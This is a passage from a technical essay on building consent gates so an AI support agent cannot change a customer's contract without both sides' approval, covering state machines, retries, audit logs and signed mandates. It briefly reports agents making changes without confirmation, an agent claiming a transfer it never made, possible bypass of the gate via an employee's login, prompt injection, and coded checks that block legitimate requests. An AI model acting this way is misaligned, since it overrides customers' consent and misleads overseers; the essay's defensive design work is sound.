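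Hosts also have a conflict of interest. Perplexity says Amazon wants to suppress a product that undermines its advertising and upselling. A broadband company could likewise ban the assistants best at finding its cheaper plans and call it a security measure. Eric Goldman's blog also raises the concern that if every website could set its own legally binding rules on agents, users would have to check each site's terms before sending an assistant there.

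The best argument for a veto is that the host has to deal with damage the user may not foresee. In its petition for rehearing, quoted by MLex (2026), Amazon argued that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against rogue actions by agents. An agent that stores thousands of customers' passwords endangers more than the one customer who chose it. Amazon says Muse appears to capture and store login details, while Meta says Muse can't see passwords and uses them from secure storage. A customer has no practical way to find out who is right.

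Amazon also compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. This analogy is less convincing. A delivery app is a business that lists many restaurants, but a personal assistant is more like a friend the customer sends to collect dinner, and few restaurants would turn that friend away.

On balance, hosts have a good case for making agents identify themselves, refusing shared passwords, and blocking agents that behave dangerously, but a much weaker case for blocking a safe, identified agent that only uses rights the client already has. Read-only access is a reasonable compromise for now, at least where mistakes are expensive. The agent can find a better plan or savings account, and the client can make the change.

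Permission to enter an account is different from agreement to change a contract. Even if Perplexity won this dispute on every point, a client's assistant would still need the company's consent to a fee waiver. Conversely, suppose the company bans agents, but a client's assistant logs in anyway and cancels the monthly plan on the client's instructions. The client may have broken the access rule, but the company would have little excuse for charging another $60.

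## Building software that holds a change until both sides agree

A consent gate is a software check that holds a change until the required approvals are on record. In the safest design, the agent can propose a change but cannot make it, because only a separate consent service has a credential that the billing system accepts for changing a plan. No published system appears to do this for approval by both sides, though researchers and cloud companies have built most of the parts for approval by one side.

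For the 24-month broadband offer, the process would go like this:

1. The support agent drafts a proposal that states the price, the 24-month term and the $200 exit fee.
2. The consent service looks up who must agree, fixes the terms, and gives the proposal a number and a deadline.
3. The service sends the same proposal to the client and to someone who can approve it for the company. If the company's standing consent covers the offer, the service records the company's yes straight away.
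4. Each person answers through their own login, and the service records the answer.
5. Once both sides have agreed, the service checks that nothing relevant has changed and switches the plan.
6. The service tells both sides the result.

The agent shouldn't be able to report either side's answer to the consent service. If it could, the record of the client's approval would be only as reliable as the agent. The company also has to block other ways to make the same change, because an agent that can open the billing system in a browser under an employee's login could bypass the consent service.

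Yu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 under both arrangements on their 120 customer-service tasks. When the surrounding software submitted the drafts, 20.8% of runs passed both the outcome and the process checks, compared with 0.8% when the agent could submit them directly. But most of the gap came from checks on the act of submitting. Without those checks, 18.3% of runs passed when the agent could submit directly, and the remaining difference could easily be chance. So taking away the agent's power to submit enforces the rule about confirmation but does little for the other rules.

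### States and transitions

A proposal is always in one of eight states.

| State | Meaning | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | The agent is still writing it | Awaiting both, withdrawn |
| Awaiting both | Neither side has agreed | Awaiting one, approved, refused, expired, withdrawn |
| Awaiting one | One side has agreed | Approved, refused, expired, withdrawn |
| Approved | Both sides have agreed, but the plan hasn't changed yet | Executed, expired, withdrawn |
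| Executed | The change has taken effect | None |
| Refused | Someone whose approval is necessary said no | None |
| Expired | The deadline passed, or the account changed first | None |
| Withdrawn | Someone took the proposal or an approval back, or the change failed and the service undid it | None |

The transitions need only a little code:

```
submit(p):
    if p.state != DRAFT: stop
    p.approvers = the people who must agree, by side
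    p.account_version = account.version
    p.deadline = now + 7 days
    p.state = AWAITING_BOTH        # nobody can edit the terms now

answer(p, person, reply):          # person comes from the login
    if p.state not in (AWAITING_BOTH, AWAITING_ONE): stop
    if now > p.deadline: p.state = EXPIRED; stop
    if person not in p.approvers: stop
    record person, reply and time
    if reply == NO: p.state = REFUSED
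    else if both sides have agreed: p.state = APPROVED
    else if one side has agreed: p.state = AWAITING_ONE

withdraw(p, person):
    if p is in a final state or p.started: stop
    if person may withdraw p: p.state = WITHDRAWN

execute(p):
    if p.state != APPROVED or p.started: stop
    if now > p.deadline or account.version != p.account_version:
        p.state = EXPIRED; stop
    if an approver has lost their authority:
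        p.state = WITHDRAWN; stop
    p.started = true               # save this before going on
    result = billing.change(p.terms, key = p.id,
                            only_if = p.account_version)
    if result is complete: p.state = EXECUTED
    else: repair(p)
```

The software also needs a timer to expire proposals that nobody answers. A side has agreed only when everyone whose approval it needs has said yes, so if Ana and Ben hold the account jointly, the client hasn't agreed until both of them have.

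The database should process each of these functions as a single step, up to the call to the billing system. Otherwise two copies of the service could read the same approved, unstarted proposal and both start it.

The states themselves are also worth checking for mistakes. Sikaroudi's software, Concordat, rejects a set of states unless the process can reach every state, can get from each one to a final state, and can't leave a final state. These checks would catch, for example, a "needs repair" state that a programmer added without any way out. They would miss a missing expiry rule, because a proposal in the "awaiting one" state could still end up executed if the client said yes.

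### Changes while a request waits

Suppose a manager approves the plan with the $200 fee, and the client then asks for a $100 fee. If the agent could edit the proposal in place, the manager's approval would be attached to terms the manager never saw. So any edit should create a new proposal with a new number. The service then withdraws the old proposal and asks both sides to approve the new one.

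When a detail changes, asking for every approval again can be wasteful. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording which facts each approval depends on. If a user changes one passenger's travel date, the software voids the approval for that passenger's flight but keeps the approvals for other passengers' flights. The researchers tested this on constructed cases in which a permission or fact changed before an action ran. When the software reused old approvals, only 14% of the changes it made were properly authorised. When it voided every approval after any change, it made no unauthorised changes, but it safely finished only 38% of cases if it could get at most four missing approvals answered. When it voided only the affected approvals, it safely finished 92%.

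All of those approvals came from one user. In a deal between two sides, the terms depend on each other, and the manager may have accepted $52 only because of the fee. So editing any term of the plan should void both sides' approval of it. The edit needn't void their approval of an unrelated change, such as a new router, which is a good reason to put unrelated changes in separate proposals.

The account can also change while the terms stay the same. If the client moves to a $45 plan on the website while the $52 offer is waiting, accepting the offer would raise their price instead of lowering it. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, because the software checks the facts and acts on them later. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that it could occur in 56 of 66 multi-step agent tasks.

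According to *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026), two common tools for building agents, LangChain's approval feature and the OpenHands toolkit, don't reread outside facts or the approval policy when an approved action runs. LangChain also matches approvals to waiting actions by their position in a list. OpenAI's toolkit ties each decision to an identifier and a fingerprint of the action's details, which should detect an edited price in the action but not a change in the client's account.

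Version numbers prevent the service from executing a proposal based on outdated account details. The account's number goes up with every relevant change, and the service executes a proposal only if the number is the same as when it asked for agreement. The number should cover only what the proposal depends on, such as the plan, the price and the account holder. Otherwise, switching the language of the client's emails would void the offer. The billing system should compare the numbers as it makes the change, because the account could still change between the service's own check and the update.

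Version numbers also keep two conflicting proposals from both taking effect. Suppose the client approves the 24-month plan and also asks to cancel. Whichever change happens first raises the version number, and the other expires. This keeps the database consistent, but the client could end up with a two-year contract just because the service processed the plan first. Since the client can cancel a monthly plan without the company's agreement, the service should carry out the cancellation at once and expire the offer.

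Another option is to allow only one open proposal for each part of the account. A telecoms policy that researchers wrote for testing agents similarly allows only one bill at a time to be awaiting the customer's payment. A forgotten proposal can then block a useful one, so the deadline has to be fairly short.

A client may approve the plan at 2:00 and change their mind at 2:01, just as the service is about to switch it. The withdrawal and the start of execution must both update the same database record, so that one comes first. If the withdrawal is first, the plan stays as it was. If execution is first, the service should tell the client that the switch has already begun and treat the withdrawal as a request to cancel. The order of these updates doesn't determine whether the client was already legally bound, because a court might find that the contract began with the second approval rather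 than the database update. The request for approval should therefore state when the deal becomes binding.

### Retries and half-finished changes

Suppose the service sends the billing system a request to charge a $200 exit fee. The billing system makes the charge, but the network fails before the reply arrives. If the service sends the request again, the client may pay $400.

To prevent this, the service sends a unique key with each request and reuses it for every retry. The billing system records the keys it has processed. When it receives one again, it returns the earlier result instead of making another charge. This works only if the billing system supports such keys, so the company should check this first.

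The service should also mark the approval as used before it does anything else. In the *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) design, that mark survives a crash, so a retry or a second worker can't use the approval again. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) describes a lasting record that ties one confirmation to one exact action and a limited number of uses. If the software tries to create the record twice, it gets the original back, so one confirmation can't create two permissions.

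Marking the approval as used prevents a duplicate but doesn't guarantee that the change happened. If the service crashes just after setting `started`, the client's plan stays unchanged even though both sides approved the proposal. When the service restarts, it needs to find such proposals and look up each one's key in the billing system. It can then record the result or safely resend the same request.

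A change can also succeed only in part. If the service cancels the $60 plan and then fails to create the $52 one, the client loses their broadband. The best fix is a billing system that makes both changes or neither. If that isn't possible, the service should create the new plan before cancelling the old one, since briefly having two plans is better for the client than having none.

The service also needs a compensating action, a step prepared in advance that makes up for the part of a failed change that went through. Here it would remove the new plan, refund any charge, and leave the client on $60 a month. Since this only restores terms both sides had already agreed to, the service has to tell them but doesn't need their approval again. The step should reverse only what the failed change did rather than restore a saved copy of the whole account. If the compensating action also fails, a person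 has to take over.

### What AWS and Cloudflare provide

Existing services can handle much of the waiting and resuming. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* describes doing this with Step Functions, a service for running multi-step processes. The process pauses and sends a token to an approval application. The application shows the decision to a reviewer and uses the token to report success or failure, which resumes the process. The reviewer never handles the credentials. If nobody answers in time, the process can notify another reviewer or fall back to a safe result, typically blocking the operation.

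AWS also advises against letting a language model rate a request's risk if the model reads the untrusted content in that request. Fixed rules should determine the final rating, since an attacker could manipulate the model into giving a low one.

Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes a function called `waitForApproval` that can pause a process for months or years without keeping the agent running. The sample code sets a seven-day limit, sends a reminder after four hours, and escalates the request after a day. For sensitive operations, another sample waits for a set number of approvals and rejects a second approval from the same user.

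A company could build a consent service on either of these, but it would have to add several things for a client outside the organisation.

The service needs to record which side each person belongs to and require agreement from each side. In Cloudflare's sample, two employees from the same side can supply both approvals.

**The approver's identity should come from a login.** The `approve` function in Cloudflare's basic sample accepts whatever name the caller sends, and the button on the sample page always sends "admin". This is fine for a demonstration, but on a public website a client could approve on the company's behalf. The client also needs a way to log in that gives no access to the company's internal tools.

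The sample code approves a process by its identifier. The service should also record which version of the proposal the person saw and reject an answer to any other version.

Both sides should see the same terms, but not all the same supporting information. AWS recommends giving reviewers the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences. A manager may need all of this, but the client shouldn't receive the company's private notes on how likely they are to leave.

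If the client doesn't answer a proposed change, the proposal should expire and the old plan should continue. A company can pass an unanswered request from one manager to another, but it can't have someone else answer for a client just because the client is on holiday.

AWS offers a different pattern for when the agent's user is also the approver. The agent pauses before acting, and the application shows the user the exact function and values to approve or reject. A company could use this pattern for the client and Step Functions for the manager, but it would still need a service connecting the two to check that both people are responding to the same proposal.

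### An instruction in the prompt or a check in code

The easier alternative is to write "get the customer's explicit yes before any change" in the agent's instructions. Most evidence on how well this works comes from two related benchmarks.

Yao and colleagues wrote 115 online shop tasks and 50 airline tasks in which the agent gets a written policy and a set of tools for reading and changing a database. The tools enforce some of the policy, for example by rejecting a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile. But the rule that the agent must get a yes from the customer before making a change appears only in the written policy, and the agent can call any tool at any time.

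A run succeeds if the database ends up in the one correct state and the agent has told the customer the necessary facts. The researchers acknowledged that an agent could pass after processing a return without confirmation. They also introduced a measure of consistency called pass^*k*, the chance that *k* separate attempts at a task all succeed. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* attempts, the estimate for that task is

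C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*c*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *c*. An agent that succeeds in three of four attempts scores 75% for one attempt, 50% for two in a row, and zero for four.

*τ²-bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecoms domain in which the simulated customer can act too. The agent can change the customer's line or plan, but only the customer can restart the phone or turn off airplane mode. A program combined small faults into 2,285 tasks, of which the benchmark uses 114. A task counts as a success if the service works at the end. Models did about 20 percentage points worse when they had to guide a customer than when they controlled every tool themselves.

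One procedure in this domain is close to a consent gate. To take payment for an overdue bill, the agent sends a payment request, waits for the customer to accept it, makes the payment, and checks that the bill is marked paid. But these steps, too, are instructions that the agent could skip.

#### Hiding the tools until the customer says yes

Sikaroudi's standard agents often made changes without the required yes when simulated customers told them to stop asking. Concordat enforces this rule in code. It has two states, "chatting" and "confirmed", and shows the model the tools for changing bookings only in the "confirmed" state. A customer message that contains "yes", "yep" or "yeah" moves the conversation to "confirmed", and any other message moves it back to "chatting". A call to a hidden tool returns an error and changes nothing.

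With these controls, neither model made an unconfirmed change. This was guaranteed, because the software and the scoring used the same test for what counted as a yes. The task completion results are more informative, and they show that the controls made little difference. With gpt-4.1, the controlled agent completed 22 of 50 tasks and the standard agent completed 20. With Claude Haiku 5.5, the controlled agent completed 105 of 128 runs and the standard agent completed 112. Neither difference was statistically significant.

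The controls also caused some failures. In 13 Haiku runs, the standard agent succeeded and the controlled agent failed. In 11 of those, the customer kept refusing to say yes, and the controlled agent transferred them to a human. Sikaroudi then added instructions to restate the change and ask again, so a good prompt is still useful alongside the code.

The test for a yes would accept "yes, but not that one", so Sikaroudi recommends a button instead. A button linked to one numbered proposal also removes the need for a program to interpret the conversation. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) includes a coded rule that blocks any change to a medical record until the agent has restated the patient's identity and the user has replied "CONFIRM", but another program still has to read the conversation and decide whether both happened.

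Agents can also ask for confirmation too often. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) describes a control that nudges an agent to go ahead when it asks again after the customer has approved. This error matters less with a consent service, because the service executes the change as soon as it has both sides' agreement, whatever the agent is saying.

#### PolicyGuide

*POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tests a system that falls between an instruction and a strict check. The system, PolicyGuide, first turns a written policy into a map of steps, such as identifying the customer, checking eligibility, getting confirmation and making the change. Before each of the agent's replies to the customer, a second language model, the verifier, reads the conversation, finds the first unfinished step on the map and tells the agent what to do next. Ordinary code records which step each of the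 customer's requests has reached.

The researchers ran each task four times with GPT 5.4 as both agent and verifier. With PolicyGuide, the share of tasks that succeeded all four times rose from 42% to 62% on average across the three domains. Most of the gain came from telecoms, where the share rose from 19% to 61%. It rose from 46% to 62% for the airline, but only from 60% to 61% for the shop, which could be chance. On the airline tasks, PolicyGuide also helped Gemini 2.5 Pro (48% to 68%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (72% to 78%).

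For a company choosing between a prompt and outside software, the most useful comparison is with an agent that was given the same map in its instructions but no verifier.

| Tasks | Standard agent | Map in the agent's instructions | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50) | 46% | 48% | 62% |
| Shop (40) | 58% | 35% | 73% |
| Telecoms (40) | 25% | 33% | 68% |

The figures are again the share of tasks that succeeded in all four runs. Better instructions helped the agent a little in two domains and hurt in the third, while having something outside the agent track the steps helped in all three.

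However, PolicyGuide blocks only the first unauthorised change after each customer message. When Kang and colleagues forced the agent to repeat the blocked change, all 182 repeats went through. The system also lets the agent carry on if the verifier fails. Both choices keep conversations moving, but a consent gate should hold a change until it has a valid approval.

The verifier also made mistakes. Of 160 telecoms runs, 18 failed. In 10 of these, the verifier sent the customer to a human even though the policy offered a fix. In the other 8, the agent told the customer that a transfer was necessary but never made it. Another 52 runs got the right result by breaking the required procedure, so 56% of runs were correct in both result and procedure, compared with 18% for the standard agent. PolicyGuide added about 40 cents to the cost of each conversation and lengthened the shop conversations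 from 35 seconds to 194.

Checks in ordinary code can fail too. Kang and colleagues also tested ToolGuard, which turns a policy into coded checks on each tool. On single attempts at the airline tasks, it raised the success rate from 87% to 97% when the agent should have refused a change, but cut it from 43% to 21% when the agent should have made one. A company that tries to write its whole policy as code may therefore block many legitimate requests.

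It is probably best to have code track the few facts about consent and leave the conversation to the model. Software can check a database to confirm that two particular people have approved a particular proposal, but it can't confirm that the client understood the exit fee. Instructions or a verifier can at least make the agent more likely to explain the fee.

### Acceptance tests

Before an agent goes live, the company should try to make the consent gate fail. Four fixed rules used by Yu and colleagues are a good starting point: the draft comes before the confirmation, the confirmation comes before the submission, the submission matches what the customer confirmed, and the agent never submits anything itself. These rules cover only the customer's side, so a two-sided gate needs more tests.

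| Test | Correct result |
|---|---|
| The agent calls the billing system directly | The billing system rejects the call |
| Two managers approve and the client doesn't answer | The proposal stays at "awaiting one", then expires |
| The client types "just do it" in the chat | The service records no approval |
| The agent changes the price after one side approves | The service voids the approval and asks both sides again |
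| The client switches plans on the website while the offer waits | The offer expires |
| Both sides approve two conflicting proposals | Only one takes effect |
| Withdrawal and execution arrive together, thousands of times | No proposal is ever both withdrawn and executed |
| The billing system's reply gets lost and the service retries | The client pays once |
| The second of two billing steps fails | The client is back on the old plan, or a person gets an alert |
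| The consent service goes down | No plan changes until it is back |
| Both sides approve and nothing else changes | The plan switches once, without another question |

The last test is easy to forget, but it matters because a gate that blocks every change would pass most of the others. The company should run the tests again whenever it adds a tool, because a new tool may offer another way to change the plan.

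### What the audit record needs

When a client complains a year later that they never agreed to the exit fee, the company needs more than a record that somebody clicked Approve. Cloudflare's sample audit table stores the process, the decision, who made it, when, and an optional reason, but not the terms. AWS adds the operation under review, the time of the notification, and any escalation. For bilateral consent, the record should contain:

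- the full terms of every version of the proposal, and the account's version number
- who proposed the change, including which agent and model
- each approver's identity, their side, and the source of their authority
- what each person saw, when, and through which channel
- every answer and withdrawal, with its time
- each check the service ran before execution, and its result
- the request key, what the billing system did, and any compensating action

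The log should record each check so that an auditor can see whether a rule passed or never ran. Besanson asks that a log let an auditor determine, for every action, which rules applied, where the software checked them, what the result was, and what happened next.

In *Write Once, Check Many*, a study of agent auditing by Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026), a language model wrote a short factual account of each of 900 stored agent runs without knowing which rules the runs would later be checked against. Another copy of the model then judged the runs against new rules using only these accounts. It did at least as well as when it read the full logs on all eight sets of rules, and significantly better on four.

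The accounts worked less well when a detail was missing. In the telecoms tasks, where the customer can also act, the accounts often listed an action without recording who took it, which caused most of the false alarms about one rule on roaming. The accounts also worked less well for rules that depended on a message's content, such as whether the agent had shared private information.

A list of tool calls with their exact values was the best record for checking rules about a single action, such as "don't cancel a reservation". But the list left out the customer's messages, and it did no better than chance on the shop and airline rules that combined several facts. A rule that the client must agree before the plan changes also combines several facts, so the company has to keep the messages as well as the actions.

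Nagarajan and colleagues recommend keeping the raw logs too, since a fact missing from a summary is missing from every later check. They also warn that finding no violation doesn't prove the agent complied, because the record may have missed one. A company can reduce this risk by checking that every plan change in the billing system has an executed proposal behind it. A change without one means that a person or an agent bypassed the gate.

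Even a complete record can't show that the client understood the fee. Because the company keeps the record, the client also has to trust that nobody has edited it, unless the approvals carry digital signatures the company can't forge.

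## Proving that both sides approved the same terms

Two recorded clicks don't show that both sides approved the same terms. Suppose a company's records show that a manager approved proposal 1042 on Monday and the client approved it on Tuesday. If somebody raised the exit fee in the stored proposal from $200 to $250 on Monday night, the record of the two clicks would look the same. The consent service shouldn't allow such an edit, but the client can't verify that it didn't. Likewise, if the client claims to have seen a $100 fee, the company can't use the clicks to disprove it.

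Digital signatures can show which terms each side approved. The most developed example for AI agents combines two standards for online shopping. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) lets a shopping agent and a merchant exchange carts and checkouts, and the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) adds signatures from both sides. Together, the two standards come close to bilateral consent, but they cover only purchases.

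### Hashes, signatures and canonical form

A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a piece of data. The widely used SHA-256 method produces a hash usually written as 64 characters, whether the data is one word or a 14-page contract. Changing $200 to $250 in the contract produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two documents with the same hash. If two people calculate the same hash from their copies, they can therefore be confident that the copies are identical.

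Anyone can calculate a hash, so it doesn't show who approved the document. A digital signature helps show this. The signer keeps a private key secret, but anyone may have the matching public key. Software uses the private key and the data to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the data. If a single character of the data changes, the check fails.

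Hashes and signatures both depend on the exact bytes, and a computer can store the same terms in more than one way:

```
{"price": 5200, "exit_fee": 20000}
{"exit_fee":20000,"price":5200}
```

These two lines mean the same thing but have different hashes. If one system receives the first line and saves it as the second, a signature on the first will no longer match. One solution is a canonical form, a set of rules about order, spacing and numbers that always turns the same data into the same bytes. UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension* requires one because people may need to check a signature months later, after the data has passed through several companies' systems. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* describes another method, which is to store the encoded text exactly as it was at signing and calculate the hash from that.

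A canonical form only standardizes formatting, so it doesn't convert "2 years" to "24 months" or dollars to cents. For the same $199 purchase, the example in AP2's *Checkout Mandate* gives the price as 199.0, while the one in AP2's *Payment Mandate* gives it as 19900. Both sides therefore have to agree on the fields and units before they sign anything.

### How AP2 collects both signatures

Google introduced AP2 in 2025, released version 0.2 in April 2026, and gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops login standards. According to the FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*, a working group will evaluate and further develop the protocol, so details may change. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) found no complete public deployment to study, so they built their own for *Beyond the Mandate*. There is therefore evidence about AP2's design,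 but little about how it works for real shoppers.

When the user is present, a purchase goes like this:

1. The user's shopping agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs the checkout, including the items and the total.
2. The platform, meaning the business that provides the shopping agent, checks the merchant's signature.
3. The user sees the terms on a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code with no language model, and approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint.
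4. The trusted surface produces two signed mandates. The checkout mandate contains the merchant's signed checkout. The payment mandate contains the amount, the payee and a hash of that same checkout.
5. The agent gives the payment mandate to whoever holds the user's payment details and gets a payment token in return. It then gives the token and the checkout mandate to the merchant.
6. The merchant checks the signatures, confirms that the terms still match the current checkout, and completes the sale.
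7. The merchant and its payment processor send back signed receipts.

AP2 calls these mandates "closed" because each covers one particular transaction. (In an "open" mandate, the user approves limits in advance and the agent fills in the purchase later.)

The trusted surface can't use a language model because AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably stop prompt injection, in which text planted by an attacker gives the model new instructions. AP2 therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker. The agent still carries the documents between the parties, but it can't alter the terms without invalidating a signature.

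The checkout mandate contains the merchant's signature, so the user's signature on the mandate also covers the merchant's. This means nobody can later attach the user's approval to a different offer. Once both sides have agreed to use the extension, UCP bars them from going back to an unsigned checkout, so an agent can't avoid the checks by leaving the mandate out.

The two sides can also sign separately. In *VCT* (2026), a system for keeping verifiable records of conversations with language models, the server and the user's device each sign the same hash, so neither can deny what both confirmed. Separate signatures would suit a consent service that lets either side answer first, whereas the merchant has to sign first under UCP.

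The signatures in AP2 prove different things to different parties.

| Signature | What it shows | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant's, on the checkout | The merchant offered these exact terms | The user and the platform |
| User's or platform's, on the checkout mandate | The signer approved that exact checkout | The merchant |
| User's or platform's, on the payment mandate | The signer approved this amount, to this payee, for that checkout | The companies that handle the payment |
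| Merchant's, on the checkout receipt | The merchant accepted or rejected that mandate | The user's agent |
| Payment processor's, on the payment receipt | The payment succeeded or failed | The user's agent and the holder of the payment details |

The receipts matter because the merchant signs before the user does. The merchant's signature shows that it made an offer, but not that it received the user's approval. Without a receipt, a merchant that regretted a low price could claim that the approval never arrived. The receipt contains a hash of the mandate, so it can't refer to another purchase.

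In a dispute, an investigator recalculates the hash from the stored checkout and confirms that the mandates and receipts all refer to it. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* doesn't specify how long each party must keep these documents or how an investigator obtains them. This gap matters for card payments because merchants, banks and card networks don't routinely share information about what the consumer authorised. EMVCo, which sets technical standards for card payments, is developing a way to register and retrieve that information, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

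### A signed version of the broadband offer

AP2's *Agent Authorization* allows others to define new types of mandate for uses beyond payments. AP2 itself covers purchases, so the following adaptation to a change of contract is only an illustration. Both sides would sign these fields:

| Field | Value | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 1042 | It identifies what each side is answering |
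| Account | 88310, version 17 | The offer lapses if the account changes first |
| Old terms | $60 a month, no commitment, no exit fee | The client can see what they would give up |
| New terms | $52 a month for 24 months, $200 to leave early | These are the terms both sides approve |
| Start date | 1 January 2027 | It fixes when the 24 months begin and end |
| Expiry | 12 December 2026, 17:00 UTC | Nobody can accept an old offer months later |
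| Full contract | Hash of the document | The company can't change the small print unnoticed |
| Random value | A long random number | Outsiders can't guess the terms from the hash |

Because the signed fields include a hash of the full contract, the client can check whether any later version matches the one they approved. Signing only a link to the contract would not allow this. In a UCP checkout, for example, the merchant's signature covers the links to pages such as its terms of service but not the text of those pages, so the merchant could rewrite a page and the signature would still be valid.

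The random value is needed because a broadband company sells only a few plans. Without it, someone who saw the hash could calculate the hash of every likely combination of price, contract length and fee until one matched. AP2 addresses the same problem by requiring either a signature method that adds randomness or a random value in the checkout.

The process would then have four steps. First, once the company has approved the offer, the consent service signs it with the company's key. Second, the client's wallet app (which holds the client's key) checks that signature, displays the terms, and signs a mandate that contains the company's signed offer. Third, the consent service checks both signatures, the account version and the expiry, confirms that the hash matches its latest version of the offer, and switches the plan. Finally, it sends the client a signed receipt. The support agent never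 has access to either key.

Suppose someone raises the fee from $200 to $250 after the company has signed but before the client has. If the old signature is left in place, it won't match the new terms, and the client's wallet will reject the offer.

The company might instead sign a new $250 offer while the client is still reading the $200 one. If the client then signs, their signature covers the $200 terms. The consent service finds that the hash doesn't match the latest offer, leaves the plan unchanged, and sends the client the new terms. (UCP has an error code for the similar case of a mandate that belongs to a different checkout.) Either way, the company can't use the client's signature to prove that they accepted $250.

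But the client may still have a deal at $200 because, under ordinary contract law, withdrawing an offer usually takes effect only when the other side learns of it. The company's signature on the $200 offer would be good evidence that it made the offer. To reduce this risk, the offer could make the deal binding only when the company issues the receipt.

### Limits of a valid signature

#### Understanding and pressure

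A signature shows that someone used a key to sign certain data. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) separates this from proof that a person understood and intended the result, which it calls an open problem. If the support agent tells the client that the company never really charges the exit fee, the client may sign willingly and the signature will be valid. It will also be valid if a relative approves the change on the client's unlocked phone or pressures the client into approving it. Aviv and colleagues similarly conclude that valid signatures in AP2 don't ensure that a purchase reflects the user's intent if someone manipulated what came before the signing.

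*Anumati* proposes that agents record their reasoning and which clause of a policy they checked before each action. This could help an auditor follow what a client's assistant did, but an assistant's explanation of the exit fee is not evidence that the client understood it.

Better enforcement doesn't help with a misunderstood deal either. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) proposes a system in which a client and a provider sign the same formal contract, and a third party they both trust lets an agent act only if it can prove that the action complies. This guarantee of compliance holds even if the agent is malicious. But if the contract contains the wrong fee, the system will enforce it.

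#### Who signs for the user

AP2 and UCP allow two kinds of user signature. In one, the user's wallet signs with a key linked to a credential from a bank or another issuer that the merchant trusts. In the other, the platform signs with its own key after the user approves. The platform's signature is easier to set up because the user needs no credential, but it shows only that the platform claims the user agreed. If the user denies agreeing, the merchant has to decide whether to believe the platform. Merchants would also need to trust each platform separately, whereas one bank credential can work with many agents.

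The wallet option involves trust too. The merchant relies on the issuer to make sure the wallet signs only after the user consents, and the user relies on the wallet to display the same terms it signs.

For the broadband offer, the client's signing key has to be on the client's device or with a third party, rather than with the platform. AP2 assumes that the agent works for the buyer, but here it works for the seller. If the company also runs the approval page and holds the client's key, it can sign for both sides. It could then produce a "client" signature on a $250 fee the client never approved, and the client would be no better protected than with a record in the company's own database.

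The device or third party also has to show the terms. A passkey, the fingerprint or face check that many websites use for login, normally shows which site sent the request but not what the client is agreeing to, so a fraudulent page could display $200 while sending the client's device a request to approve $250.

#### When the payment covers less than the mandate

The signature that moves the money may not cover everything the user approved. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for agents that pay in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to keep a steady value, usually one dollar. A card issuer can check the merchant, amount and expiry before money moves, but the blockchain program that runs a stablecoin checks only the fields that the user's wallet signed. Those fields usually include the amount and the recipient, but they may not include which order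 the payment is for or who is allowed to submit the payment.

You et al. sampled 26,653 payments made with signed authorisations between May and November 2026, on one blockchain and in one stablecoin. In 98.7% of them, anyone who obtained a copy of the signed authorisation could have submitted it. That person couldn't raise the amount or redirect the money, but they could delay the payment or, if the merchant kept poor records, present it as payment for a different order at the same price. The researchers measured how often this was possible, not whether anybody had done it. The median payment was about half a cent, so the finding matters mainly as a warning for larger payments.

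The main proposed fix is to include the terms in what the wallet signs. Each authorisation already contains a one-time number that the signer chooses, and that number can be a hash of the mandate. The merchant can then recalculate the hash to confirm which order the payment is for. In tests on copies of the real payment software, this stopped every attempt to pass off a payment for one order as payment for another. The user still has to trust the wallet to show the mandate and calculate its hash correctly.

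Controlling who may submit the payment is harder. If a separate company submits it for an ordinary merchant account, the payment has to go through an intermediary program on the blockchain. When You and colleagues tried this with a popular wallet, the approval screen named the intermediary as the recipient and didn't mention the merchant. So the payment followed the mandate more closely, but the user approved it with less information.

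A broadband company could have the same kind of gap even if it doesn't use cryptocurrency. Suppose both sides sign a term that cancels the exit fee if the client moves somewhere the company doesn't serve. If the billing system has no field for that exception, it will charge the $200 anyway. The signed terms would help the client get the money back, but they wouldn't prevent the charge. Before offering a term, the company should check that its billing system can apply it.

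### When a database record is enough

Many changes don't need the extra signatures, which are there because an agent sits between the two sides and could alter what passes through it. According to AP2, ordinary web security is sufficient when neither end of the exchange uses an AI model, and a normal online checkout can often replace the signed mandates when the user approves a purchase directly.

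When a consent service collects both sides' answers itself, the agent doesn't relay them, so a database entry with the full terms is reasonable evidence of what they approved. The entry can also be enough legally, because the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets a company prove in any manner that an electronic signature belongs to a particular person and requires no special technology.

The company can still edit its own database, so an easy improvement is to email the client a copy of the full terms, signed with the company's key, as soon as both sides have approved them. If the company later claims that the fee was $250, the client can produce the signed copy showing $200. The client needs no wallet or key. If the client denies having agreed, the company still has to rely on its login records, but that is probably an acceptable risk for a $200 fee. Emailing signed terms is likely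 the best choice for most consumer contracts.

Signatures from both sides make more sense when the terms pass through agents or several companies' systems, when neither side trusts the other to keep the record, or when a lot of money is at stake. A three-year contract between two businesses whose agents negotiated the price could meet all three conditions.

Signatures also take work to maintain, because clients lose phones and companies replace their keys. Under UCP, a merchant publishes its public keys on its own website. If the broadband company did the same and later took down an old key, a client disputing the exit fee in 2028 might be unable to show that the 2026 signature was the company's. The client's copy should include the public key, and someone other than the company should keep a record of whose key it was.

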